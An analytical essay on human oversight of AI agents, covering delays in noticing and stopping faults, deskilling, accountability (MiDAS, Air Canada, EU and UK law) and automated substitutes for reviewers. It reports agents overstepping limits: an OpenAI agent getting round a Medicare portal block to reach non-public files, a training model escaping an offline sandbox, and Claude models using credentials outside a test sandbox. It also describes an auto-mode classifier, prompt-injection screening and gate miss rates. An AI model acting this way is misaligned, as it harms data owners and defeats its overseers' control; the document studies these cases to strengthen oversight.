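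Amazon denied that AI autonomy was the problem, but it responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, which puts a second person in the loop. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a further rule that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed the report, so of the two measures, only the peer review is firm evidence that the company added a human check after an incident. If the March rule did exist, its value would depend on how many changes each senior engineer had to approve in a day.

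### How long it takes to notice

PocketOS noticed within minutes because its software stopped working, but other harms cause no such outage. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, an agent was looking for information on public spending on medicines. An Australian website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some of the data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) adds that it wrote files to an internal server.

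OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It notified the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September, and told ITPro it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The notice went to a public mailbox where researchers report security weaknesses. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five more days to inform the national cyber security authorities.

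According to the government, the damage was minor. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. In the formula, t was very large and d was close to zero. The low damage was due as much to luck as to design, since nobody would have noticed any sooner if the files had been more sensitive.

The case also splits t into two parts. OpenAI could stop its agent, but only the Australians could examine their server, close the gap and judge what the exposed files were worth. For them, the delay lasted 84 days, and OpenAI controlled the last 30. A reviewer inside OpenAI might have caught the agent in June without shortening those 30 days. Shortening them takes an obligation to report. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes the government's plan to impose one in legislation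 it intends to introduce in 2027. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament, they notify at their own discretion.

### How long it takes to stop

A company may notice a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access. The monitoring system raised an alert, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes, according to Doan, in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had a person on the loop throughout, but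 it lacked a working control and a clear rule about using it.

OpenAI announced a replacement, Control Room, in November. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that it gives every research job an identification number. When a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by having Control Room mark its number as terminated, after which the model produces nothing more for it. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. If Control Room fails, all requests fail too.

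CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Noticing the problem and deciding to stop come first and take much longer. In August, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff were to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation was a false alarm. If both periods were used in full, the order would reach Control Room after an hour, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. At the faulty refund pipeline's rate, the hour would cost 10,000 dollars and the 35 seconds about 97 dollars. Either delay would be too long to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

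Stopping the model also doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. CIOL notes that a research job can keep running after it loses access to the model. In the refund pipeline, a program the agent has told to pay 300 customers might keep paying them. A halt can also leave cases half done, with the money sent but no letter written, so whoever restarts the pipeline has to work out which customers are still owed a refund.

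The August rule requires a justification for continuing rather than for halting, and arithmetic supports that for the retailer. Suppose an hour's halt costs it 200 dollars in complaints and extra work (another invented figure), while an hour of a real fault costs 10,000. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2%, so a clerk who waits until she is sure will wait far too long. But an employee who expects a reprimand for every false alarm has good reason to wait. OpenAI has not published how many of its own stops were unnecessary.

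### Taking over the work

Customers are still owed their refunds after the pipeline is halted. If settling a case by hand takes a clerk ten minutes, a day's 1,000 cases need 167 hours, or 21 clerks working eight hours each. A retailer that has kept one clerk can stop the pipeline but cannot handle all the cases by hand, and the backlog will put pressure on whoever decides when to restart it.

The people who remain must also be skilled enough to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. A takeover usually happens when something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than the ordinary work did. But people keep such skills through practice, and automation removes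 most of that practice.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. A better agent makes this harder, because its supervisor sees fewer faults. An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators in manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Knight's staff knew their trading system well and still made the fault worse, because they had to act before they had worked out what the system was doing. People under that kind of pressure can keep going after a mistake, although Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made one stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

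Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people work on a navigation task with a computer adviser at several levels of automation. When the adviser failed, people who had been less involved understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of this to the change from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer. The problem can therefore occur without any loss of skill. An expert clerk who has spent the morning glancing at finished refunds may need some time before she can handle the next complaint properly.

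How much this matters depends on the time available. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft immediately, but a refund can usually wait until the clerk has read the file, so the retailer can often stop first and then decide what to do. Crane's customers had less time because drivers were standing at their counters. They managed partly because other companies' systems held copies of the bookings and somebody knew where to find them.

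### Losing the skill

The best-known recent evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it, and the study compared those with examinations from before the system arrived.

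In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

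However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 before to 1,382 after, if examinations with AI are included. Busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed, and three months is a short time for specialists to lose a skill they have practised for years. Loss of concentration from getting used to an on-screen prompt would fit the dates better and might reverse much sooner. The study cannot separate these explanations, so it does not establish how fast skill fades, but it does justify measuring how people perform when the AI is off, which few companies do.

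*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment from January 2026, addresses a different problem, which is that people may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The assisted group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference could be due to chance. Programmers who used the assistant to ask how things worked did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code.

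The quiz came straight after a short task, so it doesn't show what happens over a year. The assistant also only answered questions in a chat window, whereas an agent would do the whole job and probably leave its user with less to learn from. Still, the result fits a warning in Bainbridge's paper that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The retailer's present clerk may have settled thousands of refunds before the agent arrived, which her replacement will not have done.

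Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The retailer could have people settle 50 of its 1,000 daily cases from scratch. At ten minutes each, these would take a little over eight hours and cost 250 dollars a day. That would keep one clerk in practice, or eight clerks for about an hour a day each, but the retailer would need 21 if the pipeline stopped for a day.

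## Who answers for a decision that no person made

Suppose the refund pipeline is running again after its fault, but one customer still has a letter refusing her claim as too late. The agent misread the delivery date, and nobody at the retailer has looked at her case. When a clerk approved each refund, a customer could at least find out who had decided and ask why. Under full automation no person made the decision, and it is less clear who owes her an explanation or a refund.

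### Cause, blame, compensation and explanation

"Responsibility" covers several things that can fall on different parties. The agent's misreading caused the refusal. The blame may belong to an engineer who ignored the courier's notice of a new date format. The retailer owes the customer her 80 dollars even if nobody there did anything wrong, because it sold her goods that arrived broken. And someone with access to the file has to work out what happened, tell her, and reverse the decision.

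A company can pay compensation without explaining itself, and an employee can take the blame for a decision without having the power to correct it. An AI agent can cause harm, but it owns nothing to pay compensation with. It can also produce an explanation, but nobody can rely on it, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession".

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

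Applied to the refused refund, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, what it would do.
2. Nobody had that control or knowledge when the agent refused this refund.
3. So nobody is to blame for the refusal.

The first premise is reasonable, but it leaves out when the person must have had control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but we still blame him because he could have refused the drink or left the car at home. It's enough that he could have known the kind of harm he was risking, even if he didn't know whom he would hit.

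This weakens the second premise. The manager who removed the clerk had control on the day she did it. An agent's errors can be quite predictable over a thousand cases even when they are unpredictable in each one. If she hadn't already measured the pipeline's 2% error rate, she could have, and she would then have known that it would get about 20 cases a day wrong, though not which ones.

Still, her earlier control makes her answerable for the choice to automate, and that choice may have been a good one. Suppose she tested the pipeline carefully, found that it made fewer mistakes than the clerks, and gave customers an easy way to complain, but it then made an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. Matthias's conclusion seems right here, but it also seems right when a well-maintained brake fails. AI may change how often this happens. It can also split the knowledge needed to foresee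 an error between companies, since the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the retailer knows its customers, and neither may know enough alone.

The conclusion also applies only to blame. The law has long made people pay for harm without blaming them. Under vicarious liability, an employer generally pays for harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without proof that it was careless. The duty to explain and correct a decision doesn't depend on blame either.

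The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. But a company can't reduce its responsibility by dismissing its reviewers, because it chose to give up that control.

### The person nearest the controls

Blame can also go to the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for cases where responsibility falls on somebody who had limited control over an automated system. The human operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

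Airline pilots are a standard example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, and that courts have consistently upheld this. One of the accidents Elish analysed is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at what they suddenly had to do. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed that arrangement.

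A clerk who must approve 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. If one goes badly wrong, the record shows her name and when she approved it, but probably not who set her quota.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, makes a related argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed about 40 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies require, which fits the low catch rates in many of the experiments described earlier. Second, requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. When critics object that an algorithm is too unreliable for its purpose, the agency can seem to meet the objection by adding a human reviewer. The agency then uses the algorithm without fixing its faults, and can blame the reviewer when the algorithm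 fails.

Green would instead require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then to submit both to public review. That is a heavy burden for a minor tool, but it requires the people who chose the system to justify it. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he was still describing reviewers with tight schedules and many cases in 2025.

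If Elish and Green are right, keeping a nominal reviewer can make accountability worse than having no reviewer. The company can blame the reviewer and tell a regulator that a human made the decision, whereas without a reviewer, an injured customer can only hold the company responsible. The company could also solve this by giving the reviewer the time and authority to do the job, so the argument is only against pretending to have oversight.

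### Michigan's automated fraud findings

MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud, is a large-scale example. From October 2013 to August 2015, it issued findings automatically by following "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had supplied. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Because MiDAS was not a learning machine, Matthias's argument from unpredictability doesn't apply to it. Even so, it was very hard to make any individual answer for what it did.

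According to the district court, the system compared claimants' records with the wages their employers had reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they didn't answer in time, the rules treated them as having committed fraud deliberately. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

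One of the rules could create a discrepancy where none existed. As the district court described in another opinion, MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight. MiDAS would record 500 dollars for each of the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have been working the whole time she was claiming. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people based on incomplete information.

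MiDAS usually ran the determinations at night and then issued the notices. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded repayment, took tax refunds and finally garnished wages. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

### What the staff added

The agency later reviewed all the fraud cases from this period that the person had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results, from which the number of reversals can be calculated.

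| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Reversals, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The better-known 93% figure, which Crootof and colleagues cite, comes from the state's first review. According to the Associated Press (2017), that review covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, but the agency's announcements describe it as the agency's work. If those 22,000 cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining 18,000.

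A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency reports that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The error rate was 44% with human involvement and 85% without it. The investigators may well have helped, but the two groups of cases could have differed from the start, for example if claimants who answered their questionnaires were more likely to reach an investigator. It was also unclear which cases belonged in which group, as one of the court cases later showed.

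By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 staff-assisted fraud findings and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of these reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Another 15% came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

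So most of these errors came from a rule that staff were following. The district court found that staff could make the determinations themselves but used the same logic trees as the computer. An investigator who applied the averaging rule perfectly would have reached the same wrong result. Without the averaging reversals, the reversal rate would have been about 13%, though some of the averaging cases might have been reversed for other reasons. The agency also reversed averaging cases by default unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do, so some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud.

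CSG, a consulting company the agency had hired, proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the system. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalty too harsh. Examiners would therefore have had good reasons not to object, much like the participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, who accepted more wrong figures when flagging an error meant extra work.

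### Notices and appeals

Appeals are meant to catch errors in the original decision, but people can appeal only if they know about the decision. The agency sent many notices to online accounts that claimants no longer checked because their benefits had ended, and others to old addresses. It did not warn people on its questionnaire that it would treat silence as fraud, although CSG had recommended making this clear. Two different notices had the same title and form number, and neither mentioned that a person with a good reason could appeal late.

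Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters in her account unread. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, conceded that she had been required to keep her address up to date. The agency could fairly say that claimants had some duty to check their messages. But an agency that treats silence as guilt has to be much surer that its messages arrive than one that only delays a decision when it gets no reply.

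Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period. Nobody appealed the other 62,784, and the agency later reversed about 70% of those. This should worry any company that takes a lack of complaints as evidence that its pipeline works.

Even those who appealed in time could lose money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, although he had been entitled to his benefits. He protested in time, and his case went to the state's hearing system, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It eventually read his evidence, and on 30 September, three weeks after he sued, it declared its own findings void.

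The volume of automated decisions had also overwhelmed the people who were supposed to correct them. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). That August the agency withdrew 8,500 cases from the hearing system for its own staff to review. By September the staff had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, or about 8% (FOX 17, 2015). A low rate is to be expected, because the people in these cases had contested the fraud finding.

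### Who paid

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors. FAST, the software company, configured almost all of MiDAS, but an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG managed the project, but its chief executive said it had no power over policy or the algorithms.

FAST and CSG also argued that the plaintiffs had no case because MiDAS had not decided their claims entirely by itself. The agency's witness said that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But the system's record marked each stage "batch", its label for an automatic change, and the changes were seconds apart and between eight in the evening and one in the morning. In December 2020 the district court rejected the companies' argument, because the logic trees required a finding of fraud whether a person or the computer applied them.

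In 2019 the region's federal appeals court let the claim against the staff go ahead, reasoning that any reasonable official would have known the alleged conduct was unlawful. By 2023 only two supervisors remained as defendants, and the same court held that they were immune. It reasoned that these plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency took any money, and that no earlier case clearly established that such notices were inadequate, according to FindLaw's text of *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The court didn't decide whether the notices were adequate. One of the two supervisors, the agency's director, had moved to "special projects" in January 2017, according to the Associated Press.

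The state was easier to hold to account than its employees. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and that the state could be liable for its agents' actions whether or not they were following an official policy. The court did not decide whether the plaintiffs' allegations were true, but its ruling meant that they could win compensation without identifying an official who was personally to blame.

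Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) says an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. The court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the department's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, said more than 3,000 people could share the money. The average payment would therefore be at most about $6,700 before legal fees. The agency had reviewed the cases of 49,910 people and was separately refunding more than $20.8 million to those whose findings it had reversed.

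Michigan has since passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. That law alone would not have prevented most of the errors in the staff-assisted cases, because an investigator was already involved in them. An agreement in a separate federal lawsuit probably did more. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists its terms, which include obtaining wage records that show which week the money belongs to, sending findings by post as well as email, and delaying collection during an appeal. These changes correct the rule, make it more likely that people learn of the decision, and stop the agency from taking money before anyone has checked. They would help whether a person or a program made the finding.

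A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee an explanation either. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) describes a case in which the agency asked a bankruptcy court to accept as settled its finding that a man had committed fraud. After a trial, the judge refused. The agency had not identified the examiner who made the finding, the examiner did not testify, and there was no evidence that he or she had considered the man's answers. In the same ruling, the judge weighed the trial evidence independently and concluded that the man had committed fraud, so the examiner's finding was correct, but nobody had been able to justify it until the court reviewed the case.

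### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have had less trouble when a single company both runs the system and deals with the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case from February 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

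Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal in British Columbia understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

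The tribunal found the company at fault without needing to identify a careless employee. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not an action such as a payment. Still, it is hard to see why a company should answer for an agent that misstates its refund policy but not for one that misapplies it.

### When European law requires a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest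 the decision.

Much depends on the word "solely", since a company could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve". Under the regulators' guidance quoted earlier, such a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

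The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that it supplied a number while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the outcome, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency had supposedly decided nothing.

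This suggests that in a pipeline, the legally important decision may come before a person signs. If an agent rates each complaint as honest or suspicious and the clerk nearly always follows the rating, a court might treat the rating as the decision. A high approval rate wouldn't settle the matter, since even a careful clerk rarely objects to a reliable agent. Records of what the clerk looked at, and of some cases in which she changed the outcome, would give the company better evidence.

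The Court of Justice added to the duty to explain in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check, and the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be.

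Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing an individual's creditworthiness, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

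Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Green's objection applies to much of this, because a provider can supply a working override and a warning about automation bias without anyone showing that the reviewers catch errors.

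These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

A system like MiDAS might escape them even then. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which fairly describes MiDAS. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so a European agency that automated its fraud findings this way would have needed a law authorising it, with suitable safeguards for the people it accused.

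### Britain moves the person to the appeal

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in provisions that took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate significant decisions about people on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

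A company that fully automates a decision must tell the person affected about it and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically, as long as someone will review the case when an applicant objects. People then review only the disputed cases. If 5% of applicants object, a reviewer can spend 20 times as long on each of those cases as she could if she reviewed every application.

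Michigan's experience shows the risk of relying on people to request a review. Most of the people it accused did not appeal, and many didn't know there was anything to appeal. A rejected loan applicant will at least notice that she has no loan, but someone who never hears of a job because a program filtered her out may not notice that she missed it. Review on request also doesn't help people who trust the first answer, who are often those with the least time or confidence to argue.

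### Liability rules from 2026

California addressed the responsibility gap directly in a law known as AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused it autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault, so companies aren't liable for everything their agents do. Ruling out the autonomy defense is close to the answer to Matthias above, that choosing to let the system act alone was a human decision.

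California's privacy regulator has also defined human involvement in unusually concrete terms, in rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The clerk who approves 1,000 refunds without reading them would not meet this definition, and neither would an investigator who could only apply the agency's logic trees.

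The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose lost records belonged to a business, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused refund.

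Most of these rules would let the retailer remove its clerk. Refunds are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and losing 80 dollars is probably not a significant effect under the GDPR, although being accused of fraud and having an account closed might be. The customer with the misread delivery date can still demand her money under the contract and ordinary consumer law. To get it without going to court, she needs someone at the retailer with access to her file and the authority to pay.

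## What can replace a human checkpoint

The retailer can replace the clerk with programs that limit what the agent can do, check its work, halt a run or reverse an action. These programs don't get tired, but they don't do everything a good reviewer did. A person in a pipeline can catch errors, authorise actions, stop or undo a run, be accountable for the outcome, and learn how the process works. Most substitutes do one or two of these jobs, and none is accountable for the outcome.

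| Substitute | What it can take over | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Authorising in advance | Wrong actions inside the limits |
| Automated gates | Authorising case by case | Permitted actions based on wrong facts |
| Tests and proof checkers | Catching errors | Errors in anything they don't test |
| AI reviewers | Catching errors | Errors the reviewer shares with the author |
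| Spending and rate limits | Stopping a run | Slow damage, and harm that costs the company nothing |
| Rollback | Undoing actions | Effects outside the company's own systems |
| Logs | Part of learning and explaining | Anything nobody reads |
| Sample audits | Learning, and measuring the other checks | Most individual errors |
| Escalation | Passing a case to a person | Cases that nothing flags |

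### Permissions and sandboxes

Nobody has to approve an action that the agent cannot take. The retailer's payment program can reject any refund that exceeds the price of the order, goes to a card other than the one that paid, or repeats an earlier refund. These checks work no matter what the agent has misread, and they cost almost nothing per case. But the program will still pay an incorrect refund if it is within the limits.

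A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can delete every file without affecting anything outside. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A refund agent has to reach the payment system, so the retailer can't isolate it completely.

Real sandboxes have openings, and closing them is safer than relying on a model not to use them. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement,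 but Mythos 5.2 also flagged that it might be in a test more often than earlier Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in ordinary work harder to predict.

### How auto mode works

Nobody can write a rule for every command an agent might run, so Claude Code's auto mode decides case by case whether to allow a command. It stopped far more planted commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and had added to it by August. Auto mode works in five steps.

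1. **Screening what comes in.** When the agent opens a file or web page, a program scans the content for prompt injection, meaning instructions that somebody has planted there to take control of the agent. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent receives the content.
2. **Sorting the actions.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go straight through. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps a record that the user can review. The user's own standing rules still apply, except for those broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and work handed to another agent, go to a classifier.
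3. **Classifying the rest.** The classifier is itself a language model. It first gives a bare yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning at length, and that second decision counts. It follows more than 20 default rules against things like destroying data, weakening security, searching for usable passwords and bypassing review.
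4. **Hard denials.** The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add to the list.
5. **Refusal and fallback.** The agent receives the refusal with a reason, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over the approvals. If the agent is running where it has no way to ask anyone, the program ends the run.

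The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. When Anthropic tried leaving in both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Human reviewers have a similar weakness. People who read an agent's account of its own code tend to go along with it, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which covers an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI.

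A classifier of this kind can take over much of a reviewer's work in authorising actions, but it can't check facts. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. A refund gate built this way would have let the agent reject the claim with the misread delivery date, because the agent has permission to reject late claims and the gate would never have received the courier's record.

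### How often the gate is wrong

The rates that Anthropic published in March and August come from very different test sets.

| Published | Test set | First stage alone | Full gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| March | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |
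| August | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | | 11% missed |
| August | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research | | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |

The second stage is meant to reduce false alarms. It cuts them from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. The 17% is the most realistic of these miss rates and also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

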